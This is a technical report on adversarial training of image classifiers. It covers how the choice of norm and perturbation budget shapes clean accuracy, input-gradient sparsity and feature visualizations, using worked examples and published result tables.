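# How the threat model and perturbation budget shape features in adversarially trained networks

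## What adversarial training is and which two settings must be chosen

Adversarial training means training a machine-learning model, most often an image classifier, on inputs that an attack procedure has altered to make the model fail. Researchers developed it as a defence, so that a classifier would keep its output when someone tampers slightly with an image. People who study the inside of neural networks also use it because the patterns that an adversarially trained classifier responds to are often easier for a person to recognize than those of an ordinary classifier. How recognizable they are depends in part on two settings that must be chosen before training: how to measure a change to an image, and how large a change the training should cover.

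### Classifiers, units and features

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and outputs a score for each class, such as "dog" or "airliner". A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, three per pixel, which most code scales to between 0 and 1. In a convolutional network, the first layers slide small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of numbers that record how strongly its pattern is present at each position. Later layers apply filters to the grids from the layers before them. Each position in a grid is a unit, or neuron, and the number there is the unit's activation. The whole grid from one filter is a channel. The last layer before the class scores is often called the representation.

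Most of this literature uses "feature" loosely to mean the pattern in an image that activates a unit or a channel, such as an edge at a certain angle, fur, or the top of a dog's head. A unit does not always match a single pattern. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows a unit in the classifier GoogLeNet that responds to two kinds of animal face and also to car bodies.

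This report refers often to two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, all 32 by 32 pixels. The version of ImageNet used for classification has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, and networks usually receive them as crops of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers each. Adversarial training at that scale takes a lot of compute, so some papers instead use Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the classes into nine broad ones such as "dog", "bird" and "insect".

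### The training objective

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) give the example of a pig that an ImageNet classifier labels "airliner" after an invisible change. Standard networks, which are trained only on unaltered images, have almost no resistance to such changes. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) tested a standard ResNet-50, a common 50-layer convolutional network. It correctly classified 76.13% of unaltered ImageNet test images, but only 0.13% when an attack could change each image by a Euclidean distance of up to 3.

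Standard training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that is high when the network gives image x a low score for its correct label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss at each image with the worst loss in its neighbourhood:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

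Here δ is the change to the image, with one entry per pixel value, ‖δ‖ is its size, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. At ε = 0 no change is allowed, so the formula reduces to standard training. The literature calls a network trained with any larger ε robust. The formulation is still in use; *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, opens its chapter on adversarial robustness with threat models and robust optimization.

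The formula leaves two settings open, the threat model and the budget. The threat model determines which changes the attack may make, and in most of this work it is specified by the choice of norm, the way of computing ‖δ‖. The budget, or radius, is ε, the largest size allowed. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The L-infinity norm is the largest single entry, ignoring sign. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute entries. If an attack changes one value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.5 and leaves the rest alone, the change has size 0.5 under all three norms. If it instead shifts all 3,072 values by 0.01, the size is 0.01 under L-infinity, about 0.55 under L2 and 30.72 under L1. An L-infinity budget of 0.01 therefore allows the small shift to every value but not the large change to one value, even though the two changes are nearly the same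 size under L2.

### One step of the attack, under two norms

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it. The procedure starts from a random point within the budget around the image, computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixel values, and takes a step of size α that raises the loss. If the step has left the permitted region, a projection brings the image back. Then the cycle repeats. (The loss goes up, in spite of the name: the descent is on the negative loss.)

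The norm determines both the gradient step and the projection. Under L2, the step in the code from the robustness library's *Input manipulation with pre-trained models* is α·g/‖g‖₂, the gradient scaled to length α. If the total change δ is then longer than ε, the projection shrinks it to length ε and keeps its direction. Under L-infinity, the step is α·sign(g), which uses only the sign of each gradient entry. The projection, as Athalye writes it in a code walkthrough, clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. Each step gives the largest possible increase in loss for a step of size α in its norm, as long as the loss is close to linear over the step.

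A toy image of four pixel values illustrates the difference. Suppose the gradient is (4, −2, 1, 2), which has Euclidean length 5, and stays the same for two steps. For simplicity, the attack starts at the image itself.

| | L2, α = 0.1, ε = 0.15 | L-infinity, α = 0.02, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Step direction | (0.8, −0.4, 0.2, 0.4) | (1, −1, 1, 1) |
| δ after one step | (0.08, −0.04, 0.02, 0.04) | (0.02, −0.02, 0.02, 0.02) |
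| δ after two steps, before projection | (0.16, −0.08, 0.04, 0.08), length 0.2 | (0.04, −0.04, 0.04, 0.04) |
| δ after projection | (0.12, −0.06, 0.03, 0.06), length 0.15 | (0.03, −0.03, 0.03, 0.03) |

The L2 attack changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient, so it puts most of its budget on the first pixel. The L-infinity attack changes the first and third pixels by the same amount, although the loss is a quarter as sensitive to the third.

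In both cases, the code then clips all pixels to the range from 0 to 1 so that the result is still an image. Croce and Hein (2021) point out that the real threat model is therefore the overlap of the norm ball with the valid pixel range. This matters a good deal under L1, where earlier papers overestimated the robustness of their networks because their PGD attacks did not account for the overlap and were too weak.

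Once the attack has finished, training takes an ordinary gradient step on θ, using the altered images in place of the originals. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues ran seven attack steps of size 2 within an L-infinity budget of 8, on a scale where pixel values run to 255, so each update of the network required seven extra gradient computations. A single large step would take less computation, but they found that at large budgets, networks trained that way overfit to the one-step attack and had no resistance to PGD.

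Experiments are needed to tell whether seven PGD steps get near the true maximum loss. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. As the paper acknowledges, this does not rule out an isolated point with much higher loss that gradient methods miss.

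Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after a given attack at a given budget, so both must be reported. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At the same budget of 8, its robust accuracy was 56.1% against a single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Any such figure is an upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy at that budget, since a better attack can only lower it.

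### What the norm and the budget may change

A larger perturbation budget most obviously affects clean accuracy, which tends to fall. Input gradients and feature visualizations matter more to a reader interested in features.

The input gradient is the derivative of a class score, or of the loss, with respect to each pixel value. PGD uses it to construct attacks. It can also be drawn as an image, called a saliency map, that shows which pixels the output is most sensitive to. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents such maps for standard and robust networks on MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. The maps from standard networks looked like noise, while those from robust networks followed edges and other structure that a person would pick out, with no processing of the gradients beyond clipping and rescaling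 for display. Later papers call this property "perceptually aligned gradients", or gradient alignment for short.

The evidence was a set of pictures, with no numerical measure or panel of judges, and Tsipras and colleagues called the experiments "only exploratory". They trained under both L2 and L-infinity, with default CIFAR-10 budgets of 0.314 for L2 and 4/255 for L-infinity. They reasoned that people classify an image the same way when its pixels change slightly, so a network trained to ignore such changes should come to rely on the features people use. That is plausible, but it gives no reason to prefer one norm to another, because people ignore small enough changes under all of them.

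A simpler experiment in the same paper shows how a budget can determine which features a model keeps. It used linear classifiers, with one weight per pixel, to tell the digit 5 from the digit 7. Standard training gave weight even to pixels that were only faintly correlated with the label, since many faint clues add up. Under an L-infinity budget, however, an attack can push every pixel by ε towards the wrong answer at once. A pixel whose average correlation with the label is weaker than ε then does more harm than good, and the adversarially trained classifier gave such pixels no weight. With a larger ε, a pixel needs a stronger correlation to be useful. Deep networks are not linear and their features are not single pixels, so this is only an analogy for them, but it makes it unsurprising that the two settings would affect what a network learns.

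A feature visualization shows more directly what a network has learned. It is an image optimized to strongly activate one chosen part of the network. The optimizer starts from an image x₀, usually random noise, and uses the gradient of the chosen activation to adjust the pixels so that the activation increases, over hundreds or thousands of steps. For entry i of the representation R, it looks for the change δ that maximizes R(x₀ + δ)ᵢ. The target can also be a unit in an earlier layer, a whole channel or a class. For a class, Olah and colleagues advise using the raw score instead of the probability, because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to suppress the other classes.

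On a standard network, this procedure on its own produces noise and fine repeating patterns that strongly activate the unit but mean nothing to a person. Olah and colleagues trace part of the trouble to layers that skip positions or pool them together, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, though they say that nobody fully understands the effect. They also see a close relation to adversarial examples, in which small, unnatural pixel patterns also have a large effect on the activations.

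The usual remedy is an image prior, which pushes the optimizer towards natural-looking pictures. The optimizer can penalize differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image, but this also weakens real edges. It can shift, rotate and rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements build up. Or it can search only among the outputs of a generative model trained on photographs, which gives the most realistic pictures but leaves the viewer unsure whether a detail came from the classifier or the generator. Olah and colleagues made their images over 2,560 steps, using random shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees, slight rescaling, and a change of coordinates that weakens fine patterns.

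Engstrom and colleagues extend the doubt about generators to priors in general, arguing that once a prior has shaped a picture, it is hard to separate what the network contributed. Their own L2-trained networks gave recognizable visualizations with no prior applied in drawing the pictures, but adversarial training had already imposed one. The norm and the budget determine the content of that prior, so anyone who reads such pictures as evidence about features has to ask what those two settings contributed.

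In practice, choosing the norm and ε takes two lines of code. The sample training script in Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues' *robustness package* (2019) sets the constraint to "2" and eps to 0.5, but it would run just as well with other values. Users who download a trained network have to choose too. Salman and colleagues released fourteen robust ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, nine with L2 budgets from 0.01 to 5 and five with L-infinity budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. They chose that range to find out which networks adapt best to new tasks, so someone who wants to study a network's features still needs to know which norm and ε suit that purpose.

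## How to compare budgets and what they cost in clean accuracy

Salman and colleagues trained robust ResNet-50s with either L2 budgets of up to 5 or L-infinity budgets of up to 8/255, which is about 0.03. These numbers can't be compared directly, even though one is more than a hundred times the other, because the meaning of ε depends on the norm, the scale of the pixel values and the size of the image. Even when all three are known, arithmetic alone does not show which two networks make a fair comparison. Clean accuracy is a better guide.

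### Converting a budget

Differences in pixel scale cause the least trouble. Mądry and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 budget of 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, which is 8/255, or 0.0314, on the scale from 0 to 1. Passing an ε of 8 to code that expects the 0-to-1 scale would let the attack replace the image with any other image. Some papers round 8/255 to 0.031, which is about 7.9/255, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks, flags their entries.

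The norm matters more. For an image with d values, every change δ satisfies

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

A perturbation's L2 length equals its L-infinity size when only one value changes, and is √d times that size when all d values change by the same amount. For an ImageNet crop, d is 150,528 and √d is about 388. An L2 budget of 3, spread evenly, therefore moves each value by 3/388 = 0.0077, or about 2/255. An L-infinity budget of 4/255 lets the attack move every value by the full 4/255, which gives an L2 length of 388 × 4/255, or about 6.1.

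By this reckoning, 4/255 is about twice as large a budget as an L2 budget of 3, but only for changes spread over the whole image. The L2 budget also allows an attack to turn three black pixels white, because that changes nine values by 1 each and √9 = 3. An L-infinity budget of 4/255 allows each value to change by only 4/255. Neither region contains the other, so no single factor converts one budget into the other. For some other pairs, one region does contain the other. The corners of the 2/255 cube have an L2 length of 3.04, so an L2 budget of 3.04 allows every change that 2/255 allows, and many others.

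Image size affects L2 budgets in a similar way. If we enlarge a CIFAR-10 image to 224 by 224 by repeating each pixel in a seven-by-seven block, any change to the small image appears 49 times. The largest entry of the change stays the same, while its L2 length grows by a factor of √49 = 7 and its L1 length by a factor of 49. CIFAR-10's usual L2 budget of 0.5 becomes 3.5 at ImageNet size, and both come to about 2.3/255 per value if spread evenly. An L2 budget of 0.5 on a full-size ImageNet image is much stricter, at about a third of 1/255 per value.

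In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) chose budgets of 3.5 for Restricted ImageNet and 3 for ImageNet by scaling up from 0.5 roughly in proportion to √d, without searching for the best value. They say the exact value mattered little for their purpose, since a CIFAR-10 network trained at 1.0 gave almost the same results as one trained at 0.5.

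Scaling by √d keeps the typical change per value constant, but it does not necessarily keep the task equally hard. A larger image gives the attack more values to change, so a fixed L-infinity radius allows a stronger attack at higher resolution, as Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) point out in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*. They were surprised to find that the robust accuracy of their networks still rose when they increased the resolution at test time.

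### What each budget cost a ResNet-50

Salman and colleagues trained all their networks from scratch with the same procedure: 90 passes through ImageNet, the same optimizer settings, and three attack steps of size 2ε/3. Within one architecture, only the norm and the budget vary, so comparing the clean accuracies shows how much accuracy is lost under each norm and budget. The third column below gives the maximum L2 length of a change that each budget allows, before clipping to the valid pixel range.

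| Threat model | ε | Longest change (L2 length) | Clean accuracy (%) | Loss against ε = 0 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 75.80 | – |
| L2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 75.68 | 0.12 |
| L2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 75.76 | 0.04 |
| L2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 75.59 | 0.21 |
| L2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 74.78 | 1.02 |
| L2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 74.14 | 1.66 |
| L2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 73.16 | 2.64 |
| L2 | 1 | 1 | 70.43 | 5.37 |
| L2 | 3 | 3 | 62.83 | 12.97 |
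| L2 | 5 | 5 | 56.13 | 19.67 |
| L-infinity | 0.5/255 | 0.8 | 73.73 | 2.07 |
| L-infinity | 1/255 | 1.5 | 72.05 | 3.75 |
| L-infinity | 2/255 | 3.0 | 69.10 | 6.70 |
| L-infinity | 4/255 | 6.1 | 63.86 | 11.94 |
| L-infinity | 8/255 | 12.2 | 54.53 | 21.27 |

L2 budgets up to 0.05 barely affect clean accuracy. The differences there are probably noise, since a double-width version of the network scored slightly higher at these budgets (77.17% to 77.26%) than without adversarial training (76.97%). The decline is visible at 0.1 and becomes serious between 1 and 3, where the ResNet-50 loses 7.6 points. Under L-infinity, the loss grows by a factor of about 1.8 each time the budget doubles.

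These figures also show that the geometric conversion predicts little about clean accuracy. The largest changes allowed in training at L2 ε = 3 and L-infinity ε = 2/255 had almost the same L2 length, but the networks' clean accuracies are 62.83% and 69.10%. The L2 network is less accurate because its attack could make nearly every change the L-infinity attack could, and could also concentrate a change in a few pixels.

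### Pairing networks by clean accuracy

If an L2 network has clearer features than an L-infinity network, the difference may come from much harsher training of one network rather than from the norm. Using the same ε for both does not rule this out, because ε is on a different scale in each norm. An L-infinity budget of 3, for example, would exceed the whole pixel range. Clean accuracy is a rough common measure of how much useful signal each network has lost in becoming more stable. The L2 and L-infinity networks of Salman and colleagues form pairs with similar clean accuracy, and the pairs still match fairly well across three architectures. Each cell below gives the L2 network's clean accuracy first.

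| L2 ε and L-infinity ε | ResNet-18 (%) | ResNet-50 (%) | ResNet-50, twice as wide (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5/255 | 65.49, 66.13 | 73.16, 73.73 | 75.11, 75.82 |
| 1 and 2/255 | 62.32, 59.63 | 70.43, 69.10 | 73.41, 72.35 |
| 3 and 4/255 | 53.12, 52.49 | 62.83, 63.86 | 66.90, 68.41 |
| 5 and 8/255 | 45.59, 42.11 | 56.13, 54.53 | 60.94, 60.82 |

The most useful pair is L2 ε = 3 and L-infinity ε = 4/255, because both are common settings on ImageNet and the two networks are within about 1.5 points of each other in all three columns. Comparing L2 ε = 3 with L-infinity ε = 8/255 would give much weaker evidence about norms, because the L-infinity ResNet-50 is 8.3 points less accurate.

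Matching networks on robust accuracy requires choosing a norm for the test attack, and that choice favours the network trained under the same norm. Singh and colleagues trained a small ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, against L-infinity changes of 4/255. Its robust accuracy was 37.1% at that budget, 28.9% against L2 attacks of size 2 and 8.8% against L1 attacks of size 75. When they started from a network that already classified unaltered images well, the L-infinity figure rose by 4.5 points and the L2 figure by 13.5, so a match under one norm would not have held under the other.

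Clean accuracy is only a rough control. Two networks that are both right 63% of the time may be right about different images, and the match means little unless they also share an architecture and a training recipe. The ImageNet network that Santurkar and colleagues used was a ResNet-50 with an L2 budget of 3, like one in the table above, but its clean accuracy was 45%, which is 18 points lower. That gap is larger than the whole drop in clean accuracy from ε = 0 to ε = 3 in the table. The two groups used different learning-rate schedules, batch sizes, weight decay and numbers of attack steps, and nobody has separated the effects of these differences here.

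### Why accuracy falls

The best-known explanation comes from Tsipras and colleagues, who built an artificial task in which no classifier can be both accurate and robust. Each input belongs to class +1 or −1. It has one strong feature, which equals the class with probability 0.95 and its opposite otherwise. It also has many weak features, each random noise with standard deviation 1 and a mean shifted very slightly towards the class.

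In a simple two-class example, one strong feature is either 1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time. There are also 10,000 independent weak features, each with a mean of +0.04 or −0.04, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature gives the right class only about 51.6% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is four standard deviations on the correct side of zero and it is almost always right. Standard training therefore relies on the weak features, which together are more accurate than the strong one. An attack that can change every feature by up to 0.08 can reverse the sign of each weak mean, which makes the average almost always wrong, but it barely changes the strong feature. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a linear classifier trained adversarially in this setting has 95% accuracy with or without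 the attack, while one trained normally has more than 99% without it and less than 1% with it.

A better classifier cannot avoid this trade-off. In 5% of unaltered inputs, the strong feature points to one class while the weak features jointly point to the other, and the weak features are right. Under attack, the other 95%, whose strong feature is right, look exactly like these inputs. A classifier cannot tell the two groups apart, so each percentage point of clean accuracy it gains on the first group lowers its maximum robust accuracy by 19 points. If its clean accuracy is 99%, its robust accuracy can be at most 19%, and at 96% the limit is 76%.

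As with the digits 5 and 7, a larger budget rules out stronger features, which fits the steady decline in the ResNet-50 figures. But the theorem is about L-infinity attacks, and L2 attacks affect the same features differently. An L2 budget of 2 is enough to turn the strong feature from 1 into −1. The same budget spread over 10,000 weak features moves each by only 0.02, and their average still gives the right class about 98% of the time. The strong feature, which survives L-infinity training, is therefore the fragile one under L2, so even in this toy task the norm determines which features a classifier has to give up.

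Researchers disagree about whether real images behave like this. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) uses a version of the task with one weak feature to object to the attack itself.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* discusses an example in which an input of class +1 has a strong feature that misleadingly points to −1, and the attack flips the weak feature to −1 as well. This makes −1 the more likely label, so a classifier that predicts −1 has not obviously made a mistake.

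Something similar happens with real images at large budgets. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked CIFAR-10 images with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and asked people to label the results. They estimate that about a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their original label. The human study was small and covered attacks on only one very robust network. Still, it suggests that adversarial training at such a budget sometimes teaches the network a label that a person would reject, which could plausibly lower clean accuracy too.

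*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) gives a broader reply, concluding that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification. If images of different classes always lie more than 2ε apart, the ε-neighbourhoods around them do not overlap, so some function labels every neighbourhood correctly. The paper argues that common image datasets are separated well enough for this, which would point to training methods as the cause of the trade-off. But the argument shows only that an accurate and robust classifier exists, not that a network of practical size can learn it from the available images.

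### How much of the loss is avoidable

Larger networks lose less clean accuracy. At an L2 budget of 3, the ResNet-18 trained by Salman and colleagues scored 16.7 points below its standard counterpart. The gap was 13.0 points for ResNet-50, 10.1 for a ResNet-50 twice as wide, and 8.2 for one four times as wide. ShuffleNet, a network designed to be small, lost 21.4 points.

The training recipe matters about as much. With basic training, the small ConvNeXt of Singh and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 64.0% at an L-infinity budget of 4/255, almost the same as the 2020 ResNet-50. Starting from a well-trained standard network raised it to 69.4%, adding heavy data augmentation raised it to 71.0%, and training for 300 epochs instead of 50 raised it to 72.4%. Together, these changes also raised robust accuracy from 37.1% to 48.6%. The budget and architecture stayed the same, so at least 8.4 points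 of the original drop in clean accuracy came from the training recipe.

On CIFAR-10, the largest gains have come with more data. The 2018 network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy at 8/255 on RobustBench. The robust figure comes from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The leading network, from Bartoldson and colleagues, trained on 300 million synthetic images and has 93.68% and 73.71%. Comparing it with the leaderboard's standard network, which has 94.78% clean accuracy, understates the loss in clean accuracy because the standard network is much smaller. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 robust networks on RobustBench with standard ones and puts the best standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 99.5%.

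The table lists strong current results at the usual budgets. The last column shows Bunzel's average gap between all robust networks in a category and standard networks of the same or similar architecture.

| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse | 95.51 | 87.28 | 3.5 |
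| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22 | 42.66 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | Swin-L | 79.7 | 62.3 | 8.5 |

MeanSparse is an operation added to a network after adversarial training. The CIFAR-100 row, from the corresponding RobustBench list, shows that the loss of clean accuracy is still large when there are many classes and few images of each. The ImageNet row comes from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), which confirmed the figures on a sample of 1,000 images, so the clean accuracy could easily be off by a point or two. On the same sample, a robust ConvNeXt-L had 78.8% clean accuracy and a robust ResNet-101 had 71.0%. Bunzel's gaps are most reliable for ImageNet, where he always found a standard network with the same architecture. For the CIFAR datasets, he often had to use a closely related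 one.

A few entries have higher clean accuracy than those in the table. One of them, MixedNUTS, reaches 95.19% on CIFAR-10, but it combines a robust classifier with a standard one, so it is a poor choice for studying the features of a robust network.

Recent training methods continue to reduce the loss of clean accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports higher clean and robust accuracy than plain PGD training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains a single network on many budgets and samples unaltered images more often than it samples any one budget. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28-10 trained this way had a clean accuracy of 94.56%, close to that of the standard network on RobustBench. Its robust accuracy was 88.49% at 1/255 but only 46.63% at 8/255, far below the leading networks.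 On this dataset, networks can now resist small perturbations with very little loss of clean accuracy, but resisting large ones still lowers it somewhat.

The 2020 figures therefore overstate how much clean accuracy a network must lose to become robust at ImageNet scale. At 4/255 the ResNet-50 lost 11.9 points and ended at 63.9%, whereas good networks now reach between 71% and 80%. Much of that rise comes from larger and newer architectures whose standard versions are also more accurate, so the loss has shrunk by less than clean accuracy has risen. Progress on the leaderboard has slowed, and its newest entry dates from 2024.

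The older networks are still hard to replace for comparing norms. Salman and colleagues trained both L2 and L-infinity networks with the same recipe, whereas RobustBench's ImageNet list covers only L-infinity at 4/255, so it has no L2 counterparts to the newer networks. Their L2 network at ε = 3 loses 13 points of clean accuracy, though a better recipe would probably have avoided part of that loss.

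## Why L-infinity training gives sparse gradients and L2 training does not

Two networks with the same clean accuracy can be robust to different perturbations, and their input gradients should differ as a result. An L-infinity attack can change every pixel value by the full budget, so every nonzero entry of the gradient helps it, however small. Training against this attack therefore pushes small entries towards zero. An L2 attack has to divide its budget among the pixels and gains little from small entries, so training against it shrinks the gradient as a whole without making it sparse. Deep networks fit this simple argument imperfectly, and the published measurements do not all agree.

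### The penalty inside the attack

If the loss is close to linear near the image, a change δ raises it by about g·δ, the sum of each entry of the loss gradient g times the change to that pixel value. The attack looks for the largest g·δ within its budget. Under L-infinity, moving every value by ε gains ε times the L1 norm of g. Under L2, moving along g gains ε times its length. Under L1, the attack spends everything on the most sensitive value and gains ε times the largest entry. All three cases have the form

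max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ε‖g‖*

where ‖·‖* is the dual norm, the most that a linear score can change under a perturbation of size 1.

We can check this with the earlier four-pixel example, whose gradient, (4, −2, 1, 2), has an L1 norm of 9 and an L2 norm of 5. The L-infinity attack with ε = 0.03 raised the loss by 0.03 × 9 = 0.27, and the L2 attack with ε = 0.15 raised it by 0.15 × 5 = 0.75.

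Adversarial training lowers the loss after the attack, which includes the penalty term, so at small budgets it amounts to standard training plus a penalty on the gradient's dual norm. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) derives this for a version of training that averages the clean and attacked losses, which halves the penalty's weight. Drucker and LeCun proposed the L2 version, a penalty on the length of the input gradient, in 1991 to help networks generalize, and called it double backpropagation.

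The same paper tests the approximation on small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. Some were trained on attacked images and others on clean images with an explicit penalty on the gradient. As the strength of training increased, L-infinity attacks had nearly the same effect as the L1 penalty on gradient size, vulnerability and accuracy, and L2 attacks had nearly the same effect as the L2 penalty. Seven-step PGD gave similar curves. The approximation is most reliable at small budgets. At 8/255, the loss can curve substantially between the image and the edge of the permitted region, and then the penalty only roughly describes the effect of adversarial training.

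### What each penalty does to a gradient

Suppose we apply one penalty step of size 0.6 to the gradient g = (3, 1, 0.5, 0.5). The step replaces g with the vector v that minimizes ½‖v − g‖₂² plus 0.6 times the penalty on v, so it balances lowering the penalty against staying close to g.

| Norm of the training attack | Penalty on the gradient | Gradient after the step | Hoyer sparsity | Gini index |
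|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | (3, 1, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| L-infinity | L1 norm | (2.4, 0.4, 0, 0) | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| L2 | L2 norm | (2.44, 0.81, 0.41, 0.41) | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| L1 | largest entry | (2.4, 1, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The L1 penalty subtracts 0.6 from every magnitude, stopping at zero, so the two weakest pixels become zero. The L2 penalty multiplies every entry by about 0.81. The penalty on the largest entry subtracts the full 0.6 from the first pixel.

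Displayed as a saliency map, the L1 result would show one bright pixel and one faint one on black. The L2 result would look exactly like the original, because software rescales a map before displaying it, which cancels any uniform shrinkage. The last result would look flatter, with the weak pixels brighter relative to the strong one.

The two right-hand columns are the sparsity scores that most of this literature uses. For a gradient g with d entries, Hoyer sparsity is (√d − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)/(√d − 1), which is 1 when a single entry is nonzero and 0 when all entries have the same magnitude. The Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, is 0 when all magnitudes are equal and approaches 1 when a few entries account for nearly all of the total magnitude. Neither score changes when every entry shrinks by the same factor.

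A real network must also separate its classes, so the penalty affects how it distributes a limited amount of gradient across pixels. Suppose the average images of two classes differ by 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 at four pixels, and a linear classifier must separate those averages as widely as possible while keeping the penalty on its weights to at most 1. With an L1 penalty, the best choice puts all the weight on the first pixel. With an L2 penalty, the best weights are proportional to the differences. If the penalty is the largest weight, all four weights should be 1. L2 training therefore also affects how much a network uses each pixel, but it weights pixels by how useful they are, with no cut-off below which a pixel is ignored.

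This is consistent with earlier work described in *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient-based explanations. In that work, L2-trained networks were better at emphasizing important features, while L-infinity-trained networks were better at identifying unimportant ones.

Sparsity here means sparsity in pixels. A gradient's L2 norm stays the same if we describe the image using other perpendicular axes, such as waves of different frequencies, but its L1 norm can change. L-infinity training favours gradients concentrated in few pixels, such as those along a thin outline rather than across a patch of fur, even though a person might well find the fur just as simple.

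### From one layer to two

In a model with a single layer of weights, an L-infinity attack lowers the margin, the score in favour of the right class, by exactly ε times the L1 norm of the weights. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) derives how this changes the weights in an average training step. If a feature's average agreement with the label is a, its weight grows at most in proportion to a − ε, which generalizes the earlier result about the digits 5 and 7. The formula describes a single step, not the final weights, and assumes that the feature, or group of features, is independent of the others given the label.

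*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. The training objective combines the ordinary loss, a measure of how far the network's output can move towards the wrong class within a distance ε of each training image, and weight decay (the usual penalty on large weights). As ε shrinks, the maximum movement of the output divided by ε approaches the dual norm of the gradient.

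The theorem describes what happens when the training set and the hidden layer grow without limit while the budget and the weight decay shrink to zero together. The budget must not shrink too fast. One schedule that works gives the network as many hidden units as there are training examples, n, and sets both ε and the weight decay to n^(−1/3), so that 1,000 examples go with a budget of 0.1 and a million with 0.01. Under these conditions the trained networks approach, at least along a subsequence, a Bayes classifier, meaning one whose average loss on the whole population is as low as possible. When many classifiers achieve that minimum, the limit is one that minimizes

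average of ‖gradient‖* over the data + α × complexity

The complexity term is the smallest weight-decay penalty with which a two-layer network of any width could represent the same function, and α is the limiting ratio of weight decay to budget. Adversarial training here breaks ties among equally good classifiers. With L-infinity attacks, it favors a smaller average L1 norm of the gradient.

Lunk and colleagues use points in a plane to illustrate how different boundaries can be equally accurate. Both labels are equally likely in a central square, so a classifier's accuracy is the same wherever its boundary crosses that square. Standard training produced a very wiggly boundary there. Training against L-infinity attacks produced a simple boundary with stretches parallel to the axes, and along those stretches the gradient has only one nonzero entry. Training against L2 attacks produced a roughly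 straight diagonal boundary.

The geometry explains the L2 result better than the L-infinity one. The boundary has to join two opposite corners of a square with sides of length 1. The diagonal has a Euclidean length of 1.41, while a path along two sides has a length of 2, so the L2 penalty strictly favours the diagonal. Both paths have an L1 length of 2, so the L1 penalty removes the disadvantage of axis-parallel boundaries but gives them no advantage. The choice between them then depends on the complexity term or the optimizer. A small L1 norm therefore makes sparse gradients more likely but does not guarantee them.

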